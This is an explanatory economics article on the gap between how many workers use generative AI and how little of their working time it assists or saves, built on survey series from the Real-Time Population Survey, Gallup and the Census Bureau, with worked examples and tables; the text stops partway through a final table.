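# The gap between AI adoption and productivity at work

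## What the gap is and how its parts fit together

The gap between AI adoption and productivity is the difference between the large share of workers who use artificial intelligence in their jobs and the much smaller share of working time it takes up or saves. Most of the evidence concerns generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, code, audio or video in response to prompts. Economists care about the gap because using AI does not raise living standards unless people produce more in the hours they work. A tool that millions of people use for a few minutes a week may do little to increase what they produce per hour.

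Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* has the longest US series on the subject. Its data come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64. In August 2026, 40.5 percent of employed respondents used generative AI for work. Workers spent 5.3 percent of all work hours using it and, by their own estimates, saved time equal to 2.1 percent of all work hours.

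The readings for the spring of 2026 were somewhat higher. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a data series from Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists who run the survey, puts the share of workers using the technology at 45.2 percent. For the same quarter, *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a FRED Blog post from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts hours assisted at 6.3 percent and hours saved at 2.2 percent. The share of workers then fell by nearly five points in one quarter, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single wave. But in both quarters it was between seven and eight times the share of hours assisted.

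Managers show a similar pattern. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds regularly used AI, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

### From users to output

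In the paper that introduced the survey's AI questions, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, argue that the economic effect of the technology depends on how many people use it, how intensively they use it, and how much more productive it makes them. With one further step for what happens to the time saved, this gives a chain of three multiplications:

- adoption rate × depth of use = assisted hours
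- assisted hours × hours saved per hour of use = time savings
- time savings × share turned into output = productivity gain

A hypothetical building-supply firm illustrates the terms. It has ten employees who each work 40 hours a week, for a total of 400 hours. Four of them use AI. The other six drive, load, stack shelves and answer the phone without it.

| Worker | Hours worked | Hours using AI | Hours saved |
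|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing manager | 40 | 12 | 5 |
| Owner | 40 | 5 | 2 |
| Bookkeeper | 40 | 3 | 1 |
| Salesperson | 40 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Six others | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole firm | 400 | 21 | 8.5 |

The adoption rate is the share of workers (or, in some surveys, of firms) that report using AI over a stated period. Here it is 40 percent. The rate counts all users equally, so the salesperson, who spends one hour a week with a chatbot, counts as much as the marketing manager, who spends twelve. The rate also depends on the period. In the spring of 2026, 45.2 percent of American workers said they used generative AI for their job, while FRED Blog put the share who had used it in the previous week at 39.2 percent.

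Depth of use is how much of a user's working time, or how many of a user's tasks, involve AI. Economists call it the intensive margin. The firm's four users work 160 hours between them and spend 21 of those with AI, a depth of about 13 percent. The national figures for August 2026 imply nearly the same thing: 5.3 divided by 40.5 is 13 percent, or about five hours in a 40-hour week. (That assumes users and non-users work equally long weeks. Bick and colleagues found that users work slightly longer ones, so the true figure is probably a shade lower.)

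AI use also looks light when measured by tasks instead of hours. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by the survey's economists, describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI on the job. But fewer than 3 percent of work tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who do them.

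Assisted hours are the working hours in which people are actively using AI, as a share of all hours worked. The total includes the hours of people who never use AI, whose assisted hours Bick, Blandin and Deming count as zero in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. At the building-supply firm, the share is 21 hours out of 400, or a little over 5 percent. This is far below the firm's 40 percent adoption rate because six of the ten employees don't use AI and the other four use it for about an eighth of their week.

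Time savings are the extra hours that workers say they would have needed to do the same work without AI, again as a share of all hours worked, with non-users counted as zero. The firm's total is 8.5 hours out of 400, or 2.1 percent. These hours are in addition to the 21 hours that workers spent with AI, not part of them. The workers did in 400 hours what would otherwise have taken 408.5, so in each hour with AI they did what would have taken about an hour and 24 minutes without it. Nationally, 2.1 divided by 5.3 gives the same ratio, roughly 0.4 hours saved per hour of use.

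If workers' estimates are right, that is a large gain for those hours. The first multiplication, which turns a 40 percent adoption rate into 5 percent of hours, shrinks the number much more than the second.

The invented firm deliberately has one person responsible for more than half of the hours saved, because real savings are also concentrated among a few people. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) drew on a survey of 38,375 US adults and found that 45 percent of workers used AI for work at least once a month. A third of all workers said that it saved them an hour or more a week. Only 9 percent said that it saved them eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all the time saved, so an average of 2 percent describes almost no individual worker.

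### The last link

Labor productivity is output per hour worked, so saved time raises it only if the firm produces more or records fewer hours. If the marketing manager spends her five saved hours on an extra campaign, the firm's output rises while its hours stay the same, and productivity goes up. If she goes home early and the firm records a 35-hour week, output stays the same while hours fall, and productivity also goes up. If she stays at her desk and works at an easier pace, she is better off, but output and recorded hours stay the same, so measured productivity doesn't change.

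Suppose half of the firm's 8.5 saved hours go into extra work and the other half into an easier pace. The firm then gets 4.25 more hours' worth of work out of the same 400, so its productivity rises by about 1.1 percent, even though four in ten of its workers use AI and each hour of use is very productive.

For the economy as a whole, Bick and colleagues calculate the last link with a standard model of production:

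gain in output ≈ labor's share of costs × (sum of hours saved × wage) ÷ (sum of hours worked × wage)

The sums run over all workers. Wages are included because the model treats a worker's pay as a measure of what an hour of their work produces, so an hour saved by a well-paid engineer counts for more than an hour saved by a cashier. Labor's share is included because output also depends on machines and buildings, so 1 percent more labor with the same equipment yields less than 1 percent more output.

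In November 2024, AI saved an unweighted average of 1.4 percent of work hours. Weighting by wages raised that to 1.9 percent, because AI users tend to earn more than other workers. Bick and colleagues then multiplied by a labor share of 0.57, taken from the economist Daron Acemoglu, to get a productivity gain of 1.1 percent. If the pay advantage of AI users has not changed since then, the 2.1 percent of hours saved in August 2026 would mean a gain of about 1.6 percent.

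Both results are a kind of upper limit because the model assumes that workers use every saved hour to produce more, which sets the final multiplier in the chain to one. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), a summary by the same economists, therefore calls the gain "potential" and warns that workers may take the saved time as leisure on the job if their employers do not know about it.

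### Two readings of the same figures

How much the gap matters depends on what one expects generative AI to become. Many economists think it may be a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most industries use, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions, as electricity and the computer did. The spread of AI across occupations fits the first part of that definition. If the other two parts also hold, a saving of 2 percent less than four years after ChatGPT's release could be the start of a much larger one. If they do not, the saving could stay near 2 percent.

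OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, takes the first view. Its report *Ending the Capability Overhang* uses "capability overhang" to mean the distance between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them, and argues that this distance is widening. On this view, low use is unused potential, and the remedy is to get people to use more of what they already have. George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's work with governments, announced the report in January in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026). He warned that countries slow to do this could fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse. OpenAI earns more when people use its products more, which is a reason to want evidence from other sources, even though the argument may be right.

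The technology analyst Benedict Evans draws nearly the opposite conclusion from light use. In a passage quoted on Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), Evans argued that a chatbot hasn't changed the lives of people who open it only once or twice a week and find no use for it on most days. OpenAI's talk of a gap looked to him like a way to avoid admitting that the company lacks clear product-market fit, meaning a product that meets a real and steady demand. Evans was writing about ChatGPT's users in general, most of whom don't pay, and not about people at work, but his argument also applies to work. Workers may use AI for an eighth of their week because it helps with only about that much of it.

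The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan offers a third interpretation, that the figures are what the early spread of a technology looks like. His slides, *AI Normal Technology*, compare the 40 percent of US adults who used generative AI with an early estimate that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, under a heading that says adoption happens at human speed. The slides then give a rise in labor productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. This follows the same chain, with each hour of use saving a quarter of an hour and all of the saved time turned into output.

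These readings differ mostly in what they predict about how much time each user will save. If workers have yet to discover most of what AI could do for them, the average user should save more over time. If they have already found the tasks where it helps, total savings should grow only as new people start using AI, and should level off when adoption does.

The record so far is short, but it suggests that total time savings grew mainly because more people used AI. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the adoption rate rose from 31.0 to 45.2 percent, an increase of 46 percent. Time savings, in the same economists' series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, rose from 1.41 to 2.17 percent of hours, an increase of 54 percent. Dividing time savings by the adoption rate shows that the average user saved about 4.5 percent of working hours at the start and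 4.8 percent at the end. FRED Blog's reading of the series, that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, may still be correct. People who took up AI in 2026 are probably lighter users than those who took it up in 2024, and their arrival would hold the average down even if every earlier user had started using AI more.

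## How many workers use AI

Total time savings have grown mainly because more people took up AI, so estimates of those savings depend heavily on how accurately surveys count AI users. Most published rates for American workers in 2026 fall between 40 and 55 percent, and rates for firms are much lower. Much of the spread comes from differences in survey questions. Two quite different surveys both give a rate of about 39 percent when compared on use for work in the past week.

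### The survey behind the main series

The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) has run since 2020 and has asked about generative AI since August 2024. It is modeled on the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly government survey behind the official US unemployment rate. The economists who run the RPS copy the CPS questions on work and demographics word for word where they can. They also collect each wave within two weeks, one of which overlaps with the week the CPS asks about. This lets them check their results against the much larger CPS sample.

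Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, draws the respondents from its online panel of about 15 million people. The working paper from Equitable Growth says the panel is not a random sample of the population. Each completed survey costs $5.50, of which the respondent gets 30 to 50 percent. Qualtrics sends invitations so that the sample roughly matches the country by sex, age, race, education, marital status, income and region. It drops people who finish in less than half the typical time or who won't promise to give their best answers. Its staff then remove roughly another 10 percent of responses because they look suspicious.

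The sample still doesn't match the CPS exactly. In the 2024 waves, 32.9 percent of respondents had no more than a high school education, compared with 37.1 percent in the CPS, and people under 25 were also underrepresented. Bick and colleagues correct for this by weighting the respondents. They adjust the weights for one characteristic at a time and repeat the process until the weighted sample matches the CPS on all of them, including occupation and the employment rate.

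Weights cannot correct for traits that the CPS doesn't measure. Someone who answers online surveys for two dollars may well be more comfortable with software than someone else of the same age, education and occupation. The economists therefore compared the RPS with government surveys on things they did not use to select the sample, such as earnings, industry and working from home, and found a close match. The most direct check for AI is ChatGPT use, which is about as common in the RPS as in other surveys, including one that drew a random sample of addresses and covered people without internet access. That comparison used surveys from 2024 and covered ChatGPT use in general, not use at work.

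The AI questions begin with a short definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Employed respondents then answer yes or no to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The question sets no time period or minimum amount of use, so respondents decide for themselves whether a few attempts months ago count.

Small changes to such questions can noticeably change the results. Before August 2025, the survey first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and only those who said yes were asked whether they used it. That month, Bick and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to either the old order or a version that began with use. In the old order, 79.6 percent said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4 percent in the new one. Some people may have said no because they guessed it would spare them further questions. Since the old order had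 missed some users, the economists raised their 2024 usage rates by five to six percentage points. The rate for August 2024 rose from 28.0 to 33.3 percent, a correction larger than the growth in adoption over the following year.

In the corrected series from Bick and colleagues, adoption at work fell from 33.3 percent in August 2024 to 31.0 percent that November, then rose in every wave, reaching 45.2 percent in May 2026. Weekly use followed a similar path, rising from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED Blog. Daily use is much less common. In late 2024, 10 percent of workers used generative AI every workday and another 17 percent used it on some workdays, according to Bick and colleagues.

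These averages combine occupations with very different adoption rates. Pooling four survey waves from August 2025 to May 2026, Equitable Growth reports rates of 87.3 percent among computer and information research scientists and about 80 percent among chief executives, but only 10.4 percent among licensed practical nurses, 7.6 percent among receptionists and 5.3 percent among animal caretakers. The highest and lowest rates may be imprecise because the ranking includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents. At that size, a rate near 50 percent could easily be off by 20 points in either direction. The broad pattern is more reliable, with high rates in computing and professional work and low rates in manual and face-to-face work.

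### The fall in August 2026

The trend broke in the next wave, in August 2026, when the figure in Harvard University's tracker fell to 40.5 percent. That was 4.7 points lower than three months earlier, the largest change, up or down, between any two waves of the series.

Could chance explain it? For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* says yes, the standard error, meaning the typical size of the chance error, is

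√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The four waves that Equitable Growth pooled had 13,920 employed respondents, or about 3,480 each. If the August 2026 wave was the same size, the standard error is a little over 0.8 percentage points for each wave and 1.2 points for the difference between them. Chance alone would produce a difference of more than 2.3 points only about one time in twenty. Weighting makes estimates noisier, but even if it added as much noise as halving the sample, that 2.3-point threshold would rise only to 3.3 points. The fall is therefore too large for ordinary sampling error to explain.

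The formula assumes a random sample, but RPS respondents are not drawn at random. If the people who answered in August differed from those who answered in May in a way that the weights miss, the rate could move by more than the formula allows. The tracker does not explain the fall, and August is the latest wave it shows. In September, the economists wrote in a column for Equitable Growth that adoption "keeps climbing", but they were using data up to May.

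The dip may be seasonal, since the series is not seasonally adjusted, but adoption rose by 2.3 points between May and August of the previous year. People also don't seem to have given up on generative AI altogether, since the share of all adults who use it for any purpose went from 62 to 60.8 percent, well within sampling error.

The best evidence against a real decline comes from the polling company Gallup, which asks employees every quarter how often they use AI in their role. Its respondents also answer online, but it recruits its panel by random sampling. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports 23,068 respondents for August 2025, and Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports 23,717 for February 2026. In samples that large, a fall of nearly five points would be obvious. The figures for the spring of 2026 come from Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, and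 those for August 2026 come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

| Quarter | RPS: uses generative AI for job (%) | Gallup: uses AI a few times a year or more (%) | Gallup: a few times a week or more (%) | Gallup: daily (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 35.1 | 40 | 19 | 8 |
| Q3 2025 | 37.4 | 45 | 23 | 10 |
| Q4 2025 | 40.7 | 46 | – | – |
| Q1 2026 | 43.4 | 50 | 28 | 13 |
| Q2 2026 | 45.2 | 52 | 30 | 15 |
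| Q3 2026 | 40.5 | 53 | 32 | 16 |

For five quarters Gallup's broadest measure stayed between five and eight points above the RPS, and the two rose together. In August 2026 the gap widened to 12.5 points because the RPS fell while all three of Gallup's measures rose slightly. This seems more likely to be a quirk of one RPS wave than a sign that workers cut back on generative AI while using other kinds of AI more. Until the next wave, the average of the May and August RPS figures, about 43 percent, is probably a better estimate for the middle of 2026 than either figure alone.

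### Other counts of workers

In a September interview published by the Richmond Fed (2026), one speaker recalled that the New York Times columnist Ben Casselman had recently written, in effect, that it is hard to find out how many firms and workers use AI.

The highest recent estimate of how many workers use AI comes from the Census Bureau. In its Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey in March 2026, the bureau asked workers which of 11 job tasks they had used AI for. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports that 55 percent named at least one. The survey described AI broadly, as the ability of computer systems to do things associated with human intelligence, and its examples included machine learning and voice recognition. Workers most often used AI to search for information or technical help (37 percent), followed by writing and generating ideas (32 percent each).

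The research group Epoch AI ran a smaller survey in the same month with the polling firm Ipsos, which recruits its panel from a random sample of home addresses. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports that half of the 2,021 adults had used AI tools in the past week. Among those who had used AI and were employed, half used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. If employed people are about as likely to use AI as adults in general, that is roughly a quarter of all workers. This figure leaves out people who use AI for work but use it more for personal tasks, such as someone who drafts three work emails a week with a chatbot and asks it about recipes every evening.

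Epoch AI also cites an October 2025 Pew Research Center report, which found that roughly one in five workers used AI on the job. That is well below the 45 percent in the poll Kemp reported for August of that year, but much closer to the 23 percent in that poll who used AI at least a few times a week.

Even surveys by the same company can disagree. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) describes a study that Gallup conducted with Jobs for the Future and the Families & Workers Fund. In that study, 28 percent of employees used AI at least weekly and 54 percent said they hadn't used it at work, so at most 46 percent had. In Gallup's quarterly poll for August 2026, 53 percent had. Timing may explain some of the difference, since adoption was rising during the two years the study ran.

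### Counts of firms

The main source on firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses, with questions mostly about the previous two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, puts the share of firms using AI at about 18 percent at the end of 2025. The share had reached a quarter by December 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

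The survey question changed in November 2025, which affects comparisons with older figures. Until then it asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and afterwards whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The Federal Reserve's data for the note show about 10 percent of firms using AI at the end of the old series and about 18 percent at the start of the new one. Some of that jump may be real growth, since adoption under the old wording had risen by 68 percent in the year to September, but at that pace two or three more months would have added only a point or two.

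In addition to the Census and RPS figures, Allen cites the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions senior leaders at US firms. Their answers in November 2025 implied that 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

At about the same time, 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be roughly right, because most firms are small and most people don't work at small firms. Suppose an economy has 100 firms. Eighteen have 200 employees each and use AI, while the other 82 have 12 employees each and do not. The 18 firms that use AI employ 3,600 of the 4,584 workers, or 79 percent. If about half of those 3,600 people use AI themselves, around 40 percent of all workers use it.

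Real adoption doesn't follow size so neatly, and Allen suggests other reasons for the differences. The person who answers for a firm may not know whether its employees use AI, or may think a few people's use of a chatbot is too minor to report. To make a good impression, some respondents may say that they use AI.

### Why the counts of workers differ

Much of the variation between surveys comes from the recall period, with longer periods giving higher figures. In the spring of 2026, 39 percent of workers had used generative AI for work in the past week according to the RPS, and 52 percent used AI at least a few times a year according to Kemp. The Northeastern University survey described earlier found that 45 percent used it at least once a month. The RPS question that specified no period gave 45.2 percent, so people who say they "use" AI for their job seem to mean roughly monthly use.

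The Census Bureau's 55 percent can also be converted to a weekly figure. Of the workers who named at least one task, 30 percent had not used AI in the last week, 46 percent had used it on some days, and 24 percent had used it every day. The 70 percent who had used it that week make up 38.5 percent of all workers, less than a point below the RPS figure of 39.2 percent for May. About 13 percent of all workers had used AI every day, the same as the daily figure that Kemp reported for February.

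Asking about specific tasks also identifies users whom a yes-or-no question misses. People who don't consider themselves AI users may still recognize "summarize information" as something they once did with a chatbot. In the Census survey, 55 percent of workers had used AI for at least one listed task, although no single task exceeded 37 percent. The additional people are mostly occasional users. In the Census survey, 16.5 percent of workers had used AI for work but not in the past week, compared with only 6 percent in the RPS.

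Some of those 16.5 percent may be counted because of the broader definition of AI. A doctor who dictates notes with speech recognition could count as an AI user for the Census Bureau but might not mention it in a survey about ChatGPT and Midjourney. None of the surveys of workers asks the same people about both AI and generative AI, so the size of this effect is unknown. The closest comparison comes from the survey of business leaders. By Allen's figures, 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that used AI of some kind, but only 54 percent at firms that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

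How a survey recruits its respondents seems to matter less than expected. The RPS has reported lower rates than Gallup all along, even though paid online panels might be expected to attract AI enthusiasts and so give higher rates than random samples. The difference in questions can explain that gap. Surveys with random samples also disagree with each other. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025), which uses the AmeriSpeak panel, another random sample of households, put daily AI use at work at 15 percent in April 2025 and 22 percent in August. Kemp reported 10 percent for August. The two headline questions don't differ enough to explain a gap that large.

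Employers do not know about all the AI use at their firms, which is one reason that managers' and workers' counts disagree. In August 2026, 53 percent of employees told Gallup that they used AI at work, but only 49 percent said that their organization had integrated AI tools. So at least 4 percent of employees were using AI without saying that their employer had brought it in. The true share is probably much higher, because many people at organizations with AI tools do not use them. Kemp found that employees lack information too, with one in five not knowing whether their organization had integrated AI.

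Workers also overlook AI that is built into other software. Someone who types a request into ChatGPT knows they are using AI, but they may not think of an email program that suggests the end of a sentence as AI. The Equitable Growth paper therefore treats the RPS rates as a lower bound. Gallup's Jim Harter told HR Brew (2025) that production workers' jobs may also involve a lot of AI behind the scenes that the workers don't see as something they use. A firm that counts its warehouse software as AI and a picker who has never opened a chatbot can therefore give opposite but correct answers about the same workplace.

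### The figures side by side

The table below groups the counts by how often people use AI for work. The weekly and daily Census figures and the Epoch AI figure are the estimates worked out above. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Source | Date | Counts | Any use (%) | Weekly use (%) | Daily use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPS (Bick and colleagues; FRED Blog) | May 2026 | Workers using generative AI | 45 | 39 | – |
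| RPS (Harvard University) | Aug 2026 | Workers using generative AI | 41 | – | – |
| Census Bureau, households | Mar 2026 | Workers using AI for any of 11 tasks | 55 | 38.5 | 13 |
| Kemp | Q2 2026 | Employees using AI | 52 | 30 (a few times a week or more) | 15 |
| Gallup | Aug 2026 | Employees using AI | 53 | 32 (a few times a week or more) | 16 |
| Gallup and partners (Chalfant) | Published Oct 2026 | Employees using AI | 46 at most | 28 | – |
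| Northeastern University | 2026 | Workers using AI | 45 (monthly or more) | – | – |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos | Mar 2026 | Workers using AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks | – | about 25 | – |
| Pew, cited by Epoch AI | Published Oct 2025 | Workers using AI | about 20 | – | – |
| NORC | Aug 2025 | Use of AI at work | – | – | 22 |
| Census Bureau, businesses (Allen) | End of 2025 | Firms using AI | 18 (past two weeks) | – | – |
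| Census Bureau, businesses (Fortune) | Reported Dec 2026 | Firms using AI | about 25 (past two weeks) | – | – |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Allen) | Nov 2025 | Labor force at firms that have adopted AI | 78 | – | – |

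## What share of working hours involves AI

Workers spent an estimated 5.3 percent of all working hours using AI in August 2026, according to the RPS. This estimate is much rougher than the survey's count of users because respondents had to remember how long they used AI the week before and choose from a few broad ranges. The ranges they chose are consistent with any share from about 2 to 8.5 percent.

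### From two answers to a share of hours

*Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact wording of the follow-up questions for people who say they use generative AI for their job. One asks whether they used it for work last week, with the options no, one workday, more than one workday, and every workday. Another asks how much time, on average, they spent "actively using" it on the days they used it, with the options less than 15 minutes a day, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours.

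These answers don't give an exact number of hours, so the economists calculate the fewest and the most hours each person could have spent using AI, then divide both by the hours the person worked that week. Bick and colleagues give the example of someone who worked 40 hours over five days, used AI on more than one day but not every day, and used it for between 15 minutes and an hour each time.

- At least: 2 days × 0.25 hours = 0.5 hours, and 0.5 ÷ 40 = 1.3 percent
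- At most: 4 days × 1 hour = 4 hours, and 4 ÷ 40 = 10 percent

The upper limit is eight times the lower one. Most of that uncertainty comes from the time per day, which could be off by a factor of four, while the number of days could be off by a factor of two.

Averaging all the lower limits, and then all the upper limits, gives a range for the whole group. In November 2024, people who had used AI for work in the past week spent between 6.0 and 24.9 percent of their hours with it. They made up 21.7 percent of workers. The other 78.3 percent count as zero, so the range for all workers was much lower:

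- At least: 21.7% × 6.0% = 1.3 percent of all hours
- At most: 21.7% × 24.9% = 5.4 percent of all hours

This range reflects only uncertainty about where people fall within the time brackets they chose. It is not a margin of error, and it doesn't allow for people who chose the wrong bracket or for an unusual sample. But the true share is very unlikely to be at either end of the range, since nearly everyone would have to be at the same end of their bracket.

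To get a single figure for their quarterly series, Bick and colleagues take the midpoint of the two limits. For the worker in the example, that is 2.25 hours, or 5.6 percent of the week. The midpoint may be too high, because the bracket from one to four hours probably contains more people who spend an hour or two than people who spend three or four. The geometric mean (the square root of the lower limit times the upper limit) gives less weight to the upper end. For November 2024, the midpoint of the range is about 3.4 percent and the geometric mean about 2.6 percent. Neither is clearly right, so the level of the series is less reliable than its direction.

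### Three ranges for the same few months

The economists have published three ranges for the share of work hours involving AI in the second half of 2024. Their first estimate, from the August 2024 survey alone, was 0.5 to 3.5 percent, as reported in VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*. The February 2025 version of the paper gives 1 to 5 percent, which is the November calculation above, rounded. The version published in the journal *Management Science* in 2026 gives 1 to 7 percent. These increases come from changes in the method, not from growth in workers' use of AI.

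The change from 5 to 7 percent probably comes from correcting for users the early surveys missed. The share of workers who had used AI for work in the past week was 23 percent in the February 2025 version and 27 percent in the version Bick and colleagues published. If those 27 percent spent 6.0 to 24.9 percent of their hours using AI, as in the earlier calculation, AI use would account for 1.6 to 6.7 percent of all workers' hours, which is consistent with the published range.

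Another problem with the August 2024 estimate is that the longest time a person could choose in that survey was more than an hour a day. In November the economists split that option into one to four hours and more than four hours, and 39 percent of users chose one of the two. Bick and colleagues report that 32 percent of users spent an hour or more a day in August and November combined, so the August share must have been well below 39 percent.

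People may have started using AI for longer within three months. But respondents often treat the list of options as a hint about what is normal, and an hour looks less extreme when the list has two options above it rather than one. The current brackets could also be affecting answers, and a survey that asked for a number of minutes might get a different total. Equitable Growth leaves the August 2024 answers out of its chart of weekly hours because they are not comparable with the later ones.

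### Growth since November 2024

The share of work hours involving AI rose from 4.1 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the comparable series reported by FRED Blog. In Harvard University's tracker, the share was 5.3 percent in August 2026. Bick and colleagues give lower and upper limits of 2.0 and 8.1 percent for the three waves from February to August 2025. The upper limit was about four times the lower one in those waves, as in November 2024. If that ratio still holds, the limits are roughly 2.5 and 10 percent for May 2026, and 2.1 and 8.5 percent for August 2026.

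The August drop in the share of working hours involving AI appeared in the same survey wave as the sudden fall in adoption, which Gallup's polls do not confirm. If that wave included too few AI users, it understates the share of hours as well. The table below therefore separates adoption from depth of use.

| Wave | Workers using AI (%) | All work hours assisted (%) | Average user's hours assisted (%) | Hours in a 40-hour week |
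|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 31.0 | 4.1 | 13.2 | 5.3 |
| May 2026 | 45.2 | 6.3 | 13.9 | 5.6 |
| August 2026 | 40.5 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 5.2 |

The share of working hours that the average user spends using AI has hardly changed. If it had stayed at 13.2 percent, the rise in adoption alone would have increased the AI-assisted share of all working hours from 4.1 to 6.0 percent by May 2026. The actual figure was 6.3 percent, so new users account for nearly all of the growth. Equitable Growth also finds that, among people who use AI at work, the average number of hours they spent using it there each week was flat from November 2024 to May 2026, although use outside work rose a little.

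As with time savings, light use by newcomers may be hiding heavier use by people who started earlier. Suppose that everyone who used AI in November 2024 still did so in May 2026, and that the people who had started since then used it half as much. For the total to be 6.3 percent, the earlier users would have had to increase their AI use from 13.2 to about 16.5 percent of their hours, or from 5.3 to 6.6 hours a week. That substantial increase would barely change the average. The published averages combine both groups, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

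It is still surprising that the average didn't rise, since AI models improved enormously between late 2024 and the spring of 2026 and people might have found more uses for them. Either better models don't lead people to spend more time with AI, perhaps because people finish the same work faster, or the gains went to too few users to shift the average.

### Occupations and industries

Assisted hours differ greatly between occupations, mainly because adoption does. The table below uses averages from Bick and colleagues for the three waves from February to August 2025. The last column, the product of the other two, is the AI-assisted share of all hours worked in each group.

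| Occupation group | Workers using AI (%) | Users' hours assisted (%) | All hours assisted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 63.5 | 16.9 | 10.7 |
| Design, media and entertainment | 55.4 | 16.6 | 9.2 |
| Management | 54.3 | 16.9 | 9.2 |
| Education | 43.4 | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Business and finance | 42.4 | 10.8 | 4.6 |
| Legal and social services | 42.3 | 13.4 | 5.7 |
| Architecture, engineering and science | 40.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
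| Sales | 31.4 | 14.5 | 4.6 |
| Health practitioners | 30.3 | 11.0 | 3.3 |
| Blue collar | 27.7 | 13.3 | 3.7 |
| Office and administration | 26.7 | 17.8 | 4.8 |
| Personal services | 19.3 | 13.1 | 2.5 |

The share of working hours assisted by AI was more than four times as large in computing as in personal services, a group that includes cooks, cleaners and security guards. Adoption was more than three times as high in computing, but the average user there spent about a sixth of the week with AI, only about 1.3 times the share in personal services. Across all twelve groups, adoption ranged from 19 to 64 percent, while the share of hours that users spent with AI ranged only from 9 to 18 percent.

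Office and administrative workers don't fit the general pattern. Only about a quarter of them use AI, but those who do spend a larger share of their hours with it than users in any other group. Adoption is fairly high among architects, engineers and scientists, but users in these jobs spend the smallest share of their hours with AI. As a result, AI assists a larger share of all hours in office work than in engineering and science, even though a smaller share of office workers use it.

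Bick and colleagues' quarterly estimates for individual occupation groups run to May 2026. The share of working hours involving AI rose from 9.2 to 15.1 percent in computer and mathematical jobs and from 4.7 to 8.4 percent in business and financial jobs. Production workers, such as machine operators and assemblers, started from a much lower level, and their share was 4.6 percent in May 2026.

| Wave | Computer and mathematical (%) | Business and financial (%) | Production (%) |
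|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 9.2 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| February 2025 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| May 2025 | 11.9 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| August 2025 | 10.4 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| November 2025 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| February 2026 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| May 2026 | 15.1 | 8.4 | 4.6 |

These figures are noisy. Each wave has about 3,500 employed respondents across 22 occupation groups, or fewer than 160 per group on average, so a few heavy users can shift a group's result. It's hard to believe that people in business and finance really halved their use of AI between November 2024 and February 2025 and then doubled it by May. The jump in computing in the latest wave may be real, since AI coding tools were improving quickly, but one wave is not enough to be sure.

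Figures by industry are older. In November 2024, Bick and colleagues found the highest share in information services, at 14.0 percent of hours, and the lowest in the combined group of leisure, accommodation and other services, at 2.3 percent. Both figures are probably a little low because they predate the correction for missed users.

### The average user and the typical user

An average of five or six hours a week is misleading for most users, because a few people use AI far more than the rest. In the 2025 waves, Bick and colleagues found that 34.9 percent of workers used AI for their jobs. Of all workers, 11.4 percent had used it every workday of the previous week, 11.5 percent on several days and 7.5 percent on one day, while 4.4 percent hadn't used it that week. On the days when they used AI, 60 percent of users spent less than an hour with it, and 10 percent spent more than four hours.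 People who used it every day also tended to use it for longer, and 24 percent of them spent more than four hours a day with it.

The table below uses these figures to give a rough estimate of who accounts for the assisted hours. It assumes that everyone works five eight-hour days and, like the official series, takes the midpoint between each person's lower and upper limits.

| Use last week | Share of workers (%) | Average hours with AI | Share of all assisted hours (%) |
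|---|---|---|---|
| Every workday, more than 4 hours a day | 2.7 | 30 | 39 |
| Every workday, up to 4 hours a day | 8.7 | 7 | 30 |
| Several workdays | 11.5 | 5 | 27 |
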